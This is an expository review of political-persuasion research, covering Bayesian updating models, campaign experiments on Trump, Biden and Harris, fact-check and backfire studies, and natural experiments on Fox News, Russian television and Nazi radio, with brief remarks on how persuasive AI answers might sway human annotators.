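No one knows how much further a better system could go. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch also counts building relationships and shaping preferences as persuasion, and a short experiment can hardly measure either. This uncertainty means that past campaigns cannot rule out large gains from a more capable system, but it is not evidence that such gains would occur.

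Defenders of the audience view can reply that ability makes little difference when the persuader has only a short text. A brilliant doctor who could ask a patient only one yes-or-no question would still miss most illnesses. A persuader with a few hundred words similarly has little chance to find out what the reader believes, present evidence or build trust. Text alone also cannot provide the money, company or status that people often use to win each other over.

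The 2026 experiments give this reply some support. After coaching, the human experts tied with an AI system limited to human speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from delivering more information more quickly. But AI systems do not normally work under these limits, and without them the AI still beat the coached experts.

The strength of the reply also depends on what the persuader is trying to change. A short text is unlikely to make a committed voter switch parties, however clever its author, but a slight influence may be enough to change which of two similar answers an annotator chooses.

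## The argument that voters resist because they already know enough

Strong prior beliefs could make voters hard to persuade in two ways. Loyal partisans might refuse to accept bad news about their own side, whatever the evidence. Or voters might take each message seriously but already have so much information that one more hardly changes their views. Both kinds of voter would look equally stubborn in a campaign experiment, but they would react differently to a candidate they knew little about.

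The idea that partisans refuse to move goes back at least to *The American Voter* (1960), in which Angus Campbell and colleagues wrote that identifying with a party raises a "perceptual screen". The other account treats voters as roughly Bayesian, which means they revise their beliefs in proportion to the strength of new evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, illustrate it with a supervisor who has heard from a dozen people that an employee does poor work. If a thirteenth person praises the employee, the supervisor will probably discount the praise. This doesn't show bias, because twelve reports outweigh one.

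### How prior knowledge weakens a message

In Gerber and Green's model, a voter has a best guess about something, such as how honest a politician is, and is more or less sure of it. Statisticians call this sureness precision (one divided by the variance). The voter's new belief is the average of the old belief and the message, weighted by their precision:

new belief = (prior precision × prior belief + message precision × message) / (prior precision + message precision)

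Suppose a message is 10 points away from what a voter believes and has a precision of 1. If the voter's prior belief has a precision of 20, the belief moves by 10 × 1/21, or about 0.5 points. If the voter is less certain, with a prior precision of only 1, the same message moves the belief by 10 × 1/2, or 5 points, which is about ten times as far.

The message's precision depends on how reliable the voter thinks it is. Gerber and Green contrast a thorough, credible investigation with a few rumours. An investigation with a precision of 20 would move even the firm voter by 5 points, and so would 20 independent messages with a precision of 1 each. Repeating one message 20 times should not have that effect, because the repeats add no new information. The shift also depends on how far the message is from what the voter already believes, and a message that matches the belief does not move it.

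Precision measures how sure people are, not whether they are right. The formula therefore predicts that a person who is certain of something false will be as hard to persuade as an expert.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Gerber and Green model the partisan screen by shrinking unwelcome news before the voter weighs it. Suppose partisans register only a tenth of any unwelcome message, so that a message 10 points from their belief has the same effect as one 1 point away would have without the screen. The table shows how far a belief would then move under each account, using the same precisions as before.

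| Candidate and message | Updating | Partisan screen |
|---|---|---|
| Well known, welcome news | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Well known, unwelcome news | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Little known, welcome news | 5 | 5 |
| Little known, unwelcome news | 5 | 0.5 |

Experiments late in a general election mostly test the first two rows, and they are too imprecise to tell such small effects apart. Voters in primaries and ballot measures have less information and also no party to defend, so either difference could explain the larger effects there. The best test is to give voters unwelcome news about a little-known candidate whose party they know.

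Older evidence gave some reason to doubt that partisans screen out unwelcome information. Gerber and Green compared yearly changes in presidential approval between 1953 and 1988. Republicans and Democrats approved of each president at very different rates, but their approval rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77. Partisans also responded to bad news about their own side about as strongly as independents did, though the estimates are too rough to rule out that partisans discounted such news by a third.

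In a famous 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence. Each side reported becoming more convinced of its original view, which seemed to go beyond refusing to be persuaded. But the researchers had asked people how their opinions had changed, rather than measuring the opinions before and after. When Miller and colleagues measured opinions directly in 1993, they found no such polarization. Gerber and Green accept that people criticize evidence they disagree with, but a Bayesian would do that too, while still moving slightly towards the view it supports.

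### Testing messages about Trump and Biden

The 2020 presidential election was a good test of this argument because voters had heard about Donald Trump constantly for years and knew much less about Joe Biden, though they knew both candidates' parties. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) reports four survey experiments run during the campaign, with 113,742 participants and 291 messages.

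Messages about Biden, both for and against him, persuaded people more than messages about Trump, so the difference wasn't simply that praise works better than attack. The successful messages changed votes as well as opinions of the candidates, and some partisans defected from their own party's candidate. If campaigns only reminded partisans of their existing loyalties, few should have defected.

Voters who read about one of Trump's failings rated him lower in that area, so they did not simply reject the bad news. But their overall opinion of him hardly changed. In *What's better than calling Trump weird?*, Broockman and Kalla explain that even criticisms voters had not heard before were unsurprising, given what they already knew about him. In terms of the formula, voters held a firm belief and the message was close to it.

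More informative messages were also more persuasive. Many real campaign attacks are vague, and the researchers' specific, factual versions worked better. This comparison helps because it doesn't rely on comparing Trump with Biden, who differed in many ways besides how well voters knew them. But the researchers' messages may have differed from the campaigns' in more than their level of detail.

Broockman and Kalla repeated the test in August 2024 with more than 100,000 people and 76 video advertisements that either attacked Trump or praised Kamala Harris. Praise won votes for Harris, while attacks moved a few people from supporting Trump to being undecided but won her no votes. Voters still had much to learn, since half of swing-state voters in another survey did not know that Harris opposed cutting Social Security benefits.

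The 2024 result is weaker evidence for the updating account because the advertisements about the less familiar candidate were all positive and those about the familiar candidate were all negative. Voters might simply have responded better to positive advertisements. The 2020 experiments are more convincing on this point because they included attacks on Biden.

### Immediate answers and lasting votes

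These survey experiments measured immediate reactions. Broockman and Kalla caution that such surveys leave out what happens next, including the other side's reply. People may also have answered based on whatever was fresh in their minds. The experiments therefore show that voters can absorb new information about an unfamiliar candidate, but not that the information would still affect them on election day.

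The updating account does fit the weaker effects of late contact in the field experiments. In the formula, each new piece of information makes a belief more precise, so the next piece changes it less. Broockman links the weaker effects to how much voters have already heard by then in *The Four Biggest Myths About Political Persuasion*, an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson.

The formula can also explain why early persuasion fades even when voters remember the message. Suppose the uncertain voter whose belief moved 5 points later receives other information with a total precision of 18, all of it supporting the original belief. The early message now has only 1/20 of the total weight, so its effect shrinks to 10 × 1/20, or 0.5 points.

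However, this can't be the whole explanation. The 2019 draft of Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (published in 2022) reports that only a third to a half of the average effect of a persuasive message remains after ten days. Many of these messages were about policies that were not the subject of an intense campaign, so participants probably didn't encounter enough new information in ten days to outweigh what they had read. Some of the decay more likely comes from forgetting, which the simple formula leaves out.

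### Voters who follow their party

Work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz raises a different difficulty. In a YouGov summary of his book *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz writes that voters' existing policy views rarely lead them to change their vote during a campaign, or even their approval of a candidate. They usually choose a candidate for another reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt that candidate's policies. According to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a news report on the book, people vote on performance even when a candidate's policies conflict with their own views.

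In an earlier paper, *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, Lenz (2009) challenged the well-known claim that when campaigns talk about an issue, voters give it more weight in judging politicians, an effect called priming. Lenz reanalysed four apparent cases using surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. Such surveys can show whether people changed their choice of politician to fit their view of an issue, or changed their view to fit the politician they already supported. Lenz favours learning and opinion change as explanations instead of priming.

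If Lenz is right, even voters who know little about a candidate's policies may be hard to win over with new information about them, because policy was not the reason for their choice. This seems to conflict with the 2024 experiment, in which advertisements about Harris's policies gained votes. The results may differ because Lenz followed voters through real campaigns, while Broockman and Kalla measured immediate reactions. Some of the most effective advertisements also described achievements, such as capping the price of insulin, which voters could treat as evidence of performance.

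A voter who trusts the Democrats on health care might reasonably treat their support for a bill as evidence that it is good. Researchers call information about which party backs a policy a party cue, and it can act like a very precise message. Suppose a voter starts with a precision of 1 on an unfamiliar bill and gives the party cue a precision of 19. The voter's belief then has a precision of 20, so an ordinary argument 10 points away will move it by only about half a point.

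A voter who has learned only who supports a bill is as hard to persuade as someone who has studied it for years. So "already know enough" somewhat overstates what many voters know. Some have a lot of information, while others have one cue that they trust. It is hard to separate the two groups in experiments on vote choice, because almost everyone in a general election has such a cue.

### Why partisans move in parallel

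Coppock finds that supporters and opponents of a policy usually react alike to the same argument. In a long series of randomized experiments, people of different parties, ages, races and levels of education moved in the direction of the information by similar amounts, typically around 5 percentage points. No group in any of the experiments moved the other way. If partisans screened out unwelcome messages, supporters and opponents should have reacted very differently.

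In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax. Coppock and two co-authors ran it on about 1,000 online workers and again on policy professionals, including journalists, lawyers and political staff. Republicans liked the idea more than Democrats did from the start, by over 1 point on a seven-point scale among the online workers and about 2.5 points among the professionals. But in both samples, the article moved both Republicans and Democrats by half a point to a full point.

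This is evidence against a strong partisan screen, but it does not fit the updating account well either. Policy professionals presumably knew more about taxes than online workers did, so under that account their views should have changed less. Perhaps Paul's plan was new to them too, or perhaps general knowledge of a subject reduces persuasion less than the formula predicts.

The formula also predicts some convergence, rather than parallel movement, when voters receive the same message. If two voters start at 0 and 8 on some scale, each with a prior precision of 1, and receive a message at 10 with a precision of 1, the first moves 5 points and the second moves 1, so the gap between them halves. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, used repeated interviews with the same voters to argue that party loyalty biases how they see political events. On this view, partisans who receive the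 same evidence for years without moving closer together must be processing it with a bias.

There are two replies. The political scientist John Bullock showed in 2009 that Bayesians need not converge if what they are judging keeps changing, as a party's performance does. Convergence can also be too slow to notice. If the two voters in the example had a prior precision of 20, one message would narrow their gap only from 8 points to about 7.6.

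Coppock does not conclude that people are Bayesian, because people can interpret evidence however they like and still follow Bayes' rule. His example is a climate sceptic who gives global warming a 1% chance of being real and thinks scientists would report it whether or not it was happening. A new report raises that estimate only to 1.01%, so the sceptic is almost impossible to persuade despite following the rule perfectly.

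The absence of backlash doesn't rule out partisan bias either. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), Andrew Little, who builds formal models of how people reason towards conclusions they like, argues that such reasoning will often weaken the effect of information without reversing it. John Sides adds that Coppock's experiments set party cues aside and make sure that people read the message. He also points out that the parties have moved apart on many issues outside experiments. This could happen even if everyone updated in the same way, because Democrats and Republicans often get different information.

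A better test would measure how sure people are beforehand and tell them exactly how reliable the new evidence is. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) did this with statements of political fact. Participants said how likely each statement was to be true, and Hill paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. They then received a series of hints, knowing that each had a three in four chance of being correct.

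On average, people moved about 73% as far as Bayes' rule required. After one supporting hint, someone who gave a statement a 50% chance of being true should have moved to 75%, but at the average rate would have moved to about 69%. People learned almost perfectly from hints that agreed with their initial belief and less from hints that contradicted it. But party members were no more biased than independents with the same initial beliefs, and the group as a whole moved towards the truth.

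Hill's participants therefore resembled the voters in the updating account, though they were modestly biased in favour of what they already thought. However, they knew how reliable each hint was, whereas voters have to guess how far to trust a campaign. The experiment also dealt only with facts, and people can accept a correction without changing their vote.

### A ceiling that depends on the listener

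The evidence fits the updating account better than a strong partisan screen, though party loyalty still affects whom people trust and which information reaches them. So there is no single limit on how far a message can move people. The same voter can be nearly immovable about Trump and open to persuasion about Biden. One message can do little to change a settled view backed by a lot of information or a strong group loyalty. It can move people much more on a low-salience question that they have thought little about and have few cues for.

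The limit also depends on the persuader. Someone who can offer relevant facts that the listener hasn't heard, from a source the listener trusts, can send more precise messages. An AI system with wide knowledge could do this even when the listener is well informed. If the listener believes the source and can't check the facts, the formula applies equally to false and true claims.

How easily an AI answer persuades the people who judge it depends mainly on how much they know about the subject. An annotator who has voted for the same party for thirty years may have no opinion on whether two medicines are safe to take together, so a confident wrong answer could strongly influence what they believe.

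## Factual beliefs that change while votes do not

Experiments on fact-checking usually find that voters accept a correction when a politician has said something false, even if it embarrasses their own party, but still vote for the same candidate. For some years, though, many journalists and researchers thought that partisans would reject such corrections.

### The backfire effect

That idea came from five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a correction. In the best-known experiment, which *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes, President Bush implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. The correction cited an official report that it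 had none. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who had not read it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect".

The backfire effect appeared in only two of the five experiments. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) describes how others turned it into a general rule that corrections make misperceptions worse, which the results did not support.

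Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They picked polarized issues, where backfire should be most likely, and none of the corrections backfired. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had expected backfire among both liberals and conservatives. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 36 topics, they found one case of backfire, again about weapons in Iraq. It disappeared when they asked the question in simpler words.

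Some of the original backfire effect may have been noise. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) linked apparent backfire to questions that measure belief unreliably. If people answer the same question differently on different days, some will seem, by chance, to believe misinformation more after a correction.

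On about 80% of the issues in Wood and Porter's experiments, how far corrections moved people's beliefs depended on their ideology, and people were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. But people across the political spectrum generally moved at least partway towards the facts.

Fact-checks also reduce belief in false claims outside the United States. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, found this in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They worked with local fact-checking organizations, according to George Washington University's *Fact Checks Curtail Misinformation Beliefs*, and randomly chose which participants saw each of 22 fact-checks.

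### Correcting Donald Trump

Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to test corrections during the 2016 presidential campaign, when party loyalties should be strongest. Their study, *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, also measured what people thought of the candidate.

One of their two experiments was about Trump's convention speech, which described a country with rising crime. The researchers surveyed 1,203 people through a polling company and 2,983 on an online marketplace for small tasks. A control group read about birdwatching, and everyone else read a news article about the speech. Some versions added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen for decades. Some of these also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who rejected the figures and, in one version, suggested that the FBI could not be trusted.

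The table shows how Trump supporters in the polling sample answered a question about crime on a five-point scale, where 5 means crime had risen a lot.

| What Trump supporters read | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Birdwatching article | 4.17 |
| Trump's claim | 4.17 |
| Claim and fact-check | 3.31 |
| Claim, fact-check and Manafort's denial | 3.62 |
| Claim, fact-check, denial and attack on the FBI | 3.65 |

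The fact-check shifted Trump supporters' factual beliefs by almost a point, and Manafort's replies seem to have undone more than a third of that shift. Yet none of the versions with a fact-check significantly changed how favourably Trump's or Clinton's supporters viewed Trump.

This speech was several weeks old, so people might already have heard the correction and adjusted their opinion of Trump. The other experiment avoided this problem because it took place on the night of the first presidential debate. The researchers asked participants to watch the debate, then showed them Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. On another five-point scale, this correction moved Trump supporters by 0.54 points and Clinton supporters by 0.34. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read the correction were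 less likely to think Trump had won the debate, but they still intended to vote for him. Only 527 people remained by then, so the experiment could have missed a shift of a few points.

In *Processing political misinformation* (2017), Swire, Berinsky and colleagues corrected four false statements by Trump and confirmed four true ones. Republicans who supported Trump believed the false statements less afterwards, but their voting preferences did not change. A second experiment attributed the explanations to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan website, and the source made relatively little difference. People seem able to accept a factual explanation from political opponents, which conflicts with the idea that only a long-trusted source can change a belief.

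The largest of these studies covers the 2020 election. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight experiments with 17,681 people, using 21 false claims that were circulating widely at the time. They measured belief on a scale from 0 (certain the claim was false) to 100 (certain it was true). Seeing a claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on average, and adding the fact-check lowered belief by 10.5. Feelings towards the politicians and groups involved changed by less than half a point on another 100-point scale.

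The gap has several possible explanations. A voter who judges a candidate on twenty things can change their mind about one and still reach the same verdict. Voters may also find little in the correction that surprises them, which is how Broockman and Kalla explain the weak effect of attacks on Trump. Swire and colleagues suggest that supporters were looking for qualities other than truthfulness. People can also accept a fact and interpret it in their party's favour, for example by blaming or crediting someone else, but Nyhan and colleagues looked for partisan explanations of the crime figures and found no evidence of them.

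The gap also appears in views on policies and vaccines. Wood and Porter told Poynter that people who read corrections had the same policy preferences as people who did not. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* describes similar experiments from the summer of 2021, in which corrections made beliefs about vaccines more accurate but did not detectably change attitudes towards the vaccines.

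### When information does change votes

Information can change votes in some elections. In 2011 the mayor of Arezzo, a medium-sized Italian city, let three economists randomize part of his re-election campaign. Kendall, Nannicini and Trebbi (2014), in *How Do Voters Respond to Information*, divided the city into four areas. Voters in the first area received facts about the mayor's competence, those in the second received facts about his political positions, those in the third received both, and those in the fourth received neither. The campaign mailed the messages to every voter in the three treated areas and also telephoned some households.

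Where voters got the competence message by both mail and phone, the mayor's official vote share rose by 4.1 percentage points. The increase in surveys was 9.5 points, perhaps because people overstated their support or because the official count included many voters who never took in the message. Mail alone had much weaker effects.

The message about the mayor's positions changed what voters believed about him, but had much less effect on their votes. A likely reason is that nearly everyone wants a competent mayor, while any political position attracts some voters and puts off others. In the economists' simulations, competence messages were also the better choice for the whole city, which the economists attribute to voters' lack of information about the candidates' quality.

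A much larger project, Metaketa I, found no such effect. Separate research teams agreed in advance to run similar experiments and publish the results whatever they were. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with 24,007 observations. Within two months of an election, the teams gave voters factual information about their politicians' performance, such as irregularities in municipal spending.

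Most teams first asked voters what they believed, to tell whether the information would be good or bad news. These beliefs had almost no correlation with the politicians' measured performance (r = 0.05), so voters had much to learn. Even so, good news changed the incumbent's support by only 0.6 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2) and bad news by 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). The effect was no larger when the news differed more from what voters had believed.

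| | Arezzo | Metaketa I |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The mayor's own campaign | Researchers, mostly with local organizations |
| Content | The mayor's competence | Incumbents' records, good or bad |
| Delivery | Letter and telephone call | Flyer, text message or video |
| Measure of votes | Official results | Surveys after the election |
| Effect on incumbent's vote | 4.1 points | 0.6 points (good news), 0.4 points (bad news) |

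The Metaketa result counts against the view that people are easy to persuade whenever they know little. The updating formula predicts a large change in belief about an unfamiliar politician if voters notice the message, trust it and think it bears on what they care about. Delivery is one plausible explanation for the gap between that prediction and the result, because flyers and text messages resemble the letters that did little on their own in Arezzo. Relevance is another, because a voter in Benin might have learned that a legislator attended more debates than others and not considered that a reason to vote for anyone.

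The two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, and the Arezzo evidence comes from one election in one city. But the weak response to the mayor's positions shows that even within one campaign, a message can change beliefs without changing many votes.

### Whether the new beliefs are sincere and lasting

Participants in an experiment can often guess its purpose, and they may say what they think the researchers want to hear. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, cites an experiment on updating memories in which "virtually all participants" correctly identified the aims. Some of the reported change in beliefs could therefore reflect politeness.

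A desire to please the researchers probably isn't the main cause of these changes in factual beliefs. Trump supporters who read the fact-check about crime rated the article as less accurate and less fair than those who read Trump's claim alone, which seems unlikely if they were trying to please the researchers who wrote it. Many effects also remain when researchers ask again a week or more later, though participants could remember the study's purpose as well as the fact.

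Partisans may also repeat a claim they do not believe to show support for their side. If some Trump supporters already knew that crime had fallen, the fact-check may have changed what they were willing to admit more than what they believed. To test for this, researchers pay people for correct answers. Payment usually narrows the gap between the parties' answers, according to Nyhan's review, but the reason is unclear. Results are mixed on whether paid participants are more accurate, and they may simply think harder or guess differently.

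Paying people for correct answers only modestly reduces false answers on the most prominent disputes, so most people who give false answers seem to believe them. Most of these studies tested what people already believed. Hill's experiment is closer to a test of correction, because it paid people for honest estimates while they were learning new information. They still revised their beliefs about three-quarters as far as Bayes' rule required.

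The best-supported objection is that the effects fade. A week after the explanations, participants in Swire and colleagues' experiment had partly returned to believing the false statements. Coppock and colleagues found that 66% of the initial effect remained after one week and about 50% after more than two weeks. They also cite two-week follow-ups in which 40% of the effect remained in Porter and Wood's international experiments and 39% in the vaccine experiments. A study of other claims about COVID-19 found no lasting effect in the United States or Britain.

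Most people also never see the correction. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website read the fact-check. Politicians and sympathetic media may keep repeating the original claim. Belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012.

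Nyhan therefore argues that false beliefs survive mainly because the effects of corrections fade, people miss corrections, and cues are repeated, rather than because people reject the facts when they see them. A more recent study by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues supports this for one of the most partisan claims in American politics. It found that even Trump supporters changed their views about fraud in the 2020 election when they were randomly assigned to see fact-checks.

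### Factual judgments about AI answers

An experiment that measured only votes would have missed the effect of the crime fact-check, which moved Trump supporters' factual beliefs by almost a fifth of the scale. Someone's resistance to changing their vote is therefore a poor guide to how strongly they will resist a factual claim. Annotators make many factual judgments, such as whether a date is right or a summary matches its source, and party loyalty rarely favours one answer.

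However, nearly all the successful corrections were true, and many cited official data. People might accept them because they are good at recognizing evidence, which would make false answers less persuasive. The experiments only partly support this. Coppock and colleagues found that false claims also moved participants' beliefs, though less than half as far as the fact-checks moved them back. Swire and colleagues found that attaching Trump's name to a statement made his Republican supporters more likely to believe it, whether or not it was true.

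The false claims in the 2020 experiments were mostly short and simple, while the fact-checks gave details and reasons. An AI system can also give details and reasons for a wrong answer, so the false claims' weaker effect on beliefs may understate the risk from AI.

Other ratings are closer to an opinion of a candidate. People rating whether an AI answer treats Trump fairly will probably draw on a settled view of him, so one new fact may barely affect their rating. They have much less prior opinion to draw on when they judge whether the same answer gives the right crime figures.

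## Effects of sustained partisan and propaganda media

Most of the messages discussed so far reached people once, or for a few seconds at a time. A television channel or radio station can reach the same people for hours every week, and its editors choose which facts they hear. Years of exposure to one partisan source should have larger effects if campaigns fail because each message is brief, but should fail too if the reason is that people resist persuasion of any kind.

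Researchers can rarely choose people's news sources, so most of the evidence comes from natural experiments. In these, something unrelated to politics, such as a hill that blocks a signal, determines who can receive a channel. Researchers must then estimate both how much votes changed and how many people were watching or listening.

### Calculating the persuasion rate

A new channel usually attracts only some of a town's residents, so a small change in the town's vote can come from a larger change among viewers. The persuasion rate adjusts for this:

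f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of people who make a choice, such as voting for a particular party, in places with and without the channel. The shares of people exposed to the channel in those places are eT and eC, and y0 is the share who would make the choice without exposure.

Suppose a party wins 40% of the vote in a town without a partisan channel and 41% in a similar town where 10% of voters watch it. Out of every 1,000 voters in the second town, 100 watch the channel, and about 60 of those would not have voted for the party without it. The one-point difference in the vote is 10 voters, so the channel persuaded 10 of the roughly 60 viewers it could have persuaded, a persuasion rate of about 17%.

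Halving the number of people counted as viewers would double the persuasion rate. The formula also assumes that the channel affects only its own audience. If viewers persuade their neighbours, the formula wrongly counts the neighbours' votes as effects of direct exposure.

### Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. Its coverage was well to the right of coverage on the other main American television networks, and by November 2000 about 20% of towns with cable could receive it. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years, because cable companies had limited space for new channels and signed their contracts at different times.

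In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in similar towns that did not. The towns that later got the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans in the two previous elections.

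Cable access to Fox News raised the share of residents who watched it at least half an hour a week by only about 3 percentage points. More people said they had watched it at some time in the past week. The table shows how the persuasion rate changes with the definition of a viewer and the towns being compared.

| | Towns in the same congressional district | Towns in the same county |
|---|---|---|
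| Effect on Republican vote share | 0.42 points | 0.69 points |
| Persuasion rate, counting anyone who watched in the past week | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Persuasion rate, counting only those who watched for half an hour | 11.6% | 28.3% |

These calculations also account for turnout, since a new Republican voter may previously have voted Democratic or not voted at all. With turnout at 56%, the adjustment replaces the last part of the formula with 1.024, so the lowest rate in the table is 1.024 × 0.0042/0.1271, or 3.4%.

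The Republican share also rose by about 0.7 points in Senate races, which Fox News mostly did not cover, so the effect did not depend on coverage of particular candidates. Some of the gain came from conservatives in Democratic areas who might otherwise have stayed at home. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News won the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationally, which was probably enough to decide the extremely close 2000 election.

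A persuasion rate doesn't measure how long people were exposed or how long the effect lasted. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a rate of 8% from earlier laboratory experiments in which Californians watched a single thirty-second political advertisement. That is as high as some of their estimates for Fox News, but the laboratory participants stated their voting intentions during the experiment, while the Fox News estimates come from real elections. The Fox News effect also seems to have lasted, since it was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000, although the channel's audience had grown by then.

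The size of the effect is less certain than the vote totals suggest. An earlier draft of the study found no effect, as the economist Alan Krueger reported in the *New York Times* in 2005. For the final version, the researchers removed towns with unreliable data, added four states and gave more weight to larger towns. If every town counts equally, the estimates are 0.14 and 0.40 points, and only the second is statistically significant.

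The record of which towns had the channel was also inaccurate. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the towns in the comparison group could receive Fox News on cable. With better data, the estimated effect on the 2000 vote is between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

### Channel numbers

By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. People watch a channel more if it is number 25 than if it is number 65, and a channel's number often depended on when it joined the local system.

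The researchers found that a one-standard-deviation difference in channel position added about 2.5 minutes a week to average Fox News viewing. This extra viewing raised the Republican vote share by about 0.3 percentage points among the people whose viewing changed. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.6 points, and it includes zero when the researchers compare only places in the same county. The estimated effect of watching more MSNBC, a rival channel that had recently moved to the left, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

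Fox News's local cable channel number predicted how much cable subscribers watched it, but not how much satellite subscribers in the same places did, since they see a national channel list. The number also did not predict how places had voted in 1996, before the channel was widely available. Both results are evidence against the possibility that cable companies gave Fox News better channel numbers in conservative towns.

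Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting to estimate how people would have voted without Fox News on cable. In the model, removing Fox News lowers the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. The effect grows because the audience roughly doubled and the coverage became more conservative. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that small changes in viewing imply a large overall effect when scaled up to everything people watch.

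That scaling is also the weakest part of the estimate. The 2008 figure implies that without Fox News, John McCain would have lost by about 20 points instead of 7. The figure relies on assumptions about how people's views change over years of watching, but differences in channel number only changed viewing by a few minutes a week. The evidence that Fox News moved some votes is much stronger than the evidence that it moved 6% of them.

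The model also suggests that a channel's influence is limited by who chooses to watch it, a limit that campaigns do not face in the same way. Three more minutes of Fox News a week in 2008 would have raised a typical Democrat's chance of voting Republican about twice as much as a typical Republican's, which was already high. But few Democrats wanted to watch it. By 2008 the channel was slightly too far right to win the most Republican votes, because more extreme coverage drove away the viewers it could still persuade.

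### Television in Russia and Ukraine

The effects can be much larger where voters have few other sources. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) examines Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. After the researchers controlled for other differences between areas, NTV's availability seemed unrelated to an area's politics.

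In areas with NTV, the government party's share of the vote was 8.9 points lower and the combined share of the main opposition parties was 6.3 points higher. The government party won only about 23% nationally, so a difference of 8.9 points was large relative to its support. Turnout was also 3.8 points lower, so some of the party's losses may have come from people who stayed at home. A survey found that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after the researchers accounted for respondents' voting intentions a month earlier.

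The government party, Unity, was only a few months old, so few Russians can have had a long-standing loyalty to it. Because the other national channels promoted Unity, NTV could tell viewers things about it that they were unlikely to hear elsewhere on television. This fits Gerber and Green's updating account, in which new information moves uncertain voters most. Unity's newness also makes the election a poor guide to how far a channel could move people who have voted for the same party for decades.

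Russian television had more mixed effects in Ukraine. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, studied the country's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea. Because of the terrain, analogue signals from Russia reached some Ukrainian towns near the border but not their neighbours. The researchers compared how these towns voted and also surveyed residents.

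On average, Russian television substantially raised support for pro-Russian parties and candidates in the Ukrainian border region. But it mainly persuaded voters in places that had supported pro-Russian candidates before. People who already disliked Russia either did not respond or became less likely to vote for those candidates. The average effect was positive partly because the region had long leaned towards Russia, and the same broadcasts might have won no votes in western Ukraine. According to the survey evidence, the broadcasts changed attitudes rather than simply encouraging existing supporters to vote.

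This reverse effect differs from Coppock's finding that supporters and opponents of a policy usually change their views in the same direction after reading an argument. One possible reason is that Ukrainians were judging a foreign state that had just seized part of their country, so they could take hostile coverage as evidence of that state's intentions. Another is that they could choose what to watch and discuss it with neighbours who disliked it, whereas Coppock's participants read one argument and answered questions. The Ukrainian result does not show which of these mattered.

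### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Germany offers an unusual test because control of its radio changed hands. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse radio reception. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government broadcast political news in its own favour, and Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, and radio helped the Nazis in the roughly five-week election campaign that followed.

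The reversal makes it harder to explain the result by some lasting difference between places with good and bad reception. If towns with good reception had been more liberal, for example, radio should have appeared to hurt the Nazis in both periods. However, when the content of the broadcasts changed in 1933, the new government was also suppressing its opponents, so listeners heard less from the other side.

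Later, Nazi radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and had the opposite effect where there had been little. As in Ukraine, the same message could persuade some audiences and repel others, even though the German government controlled the radio and had silenced most of its critics.

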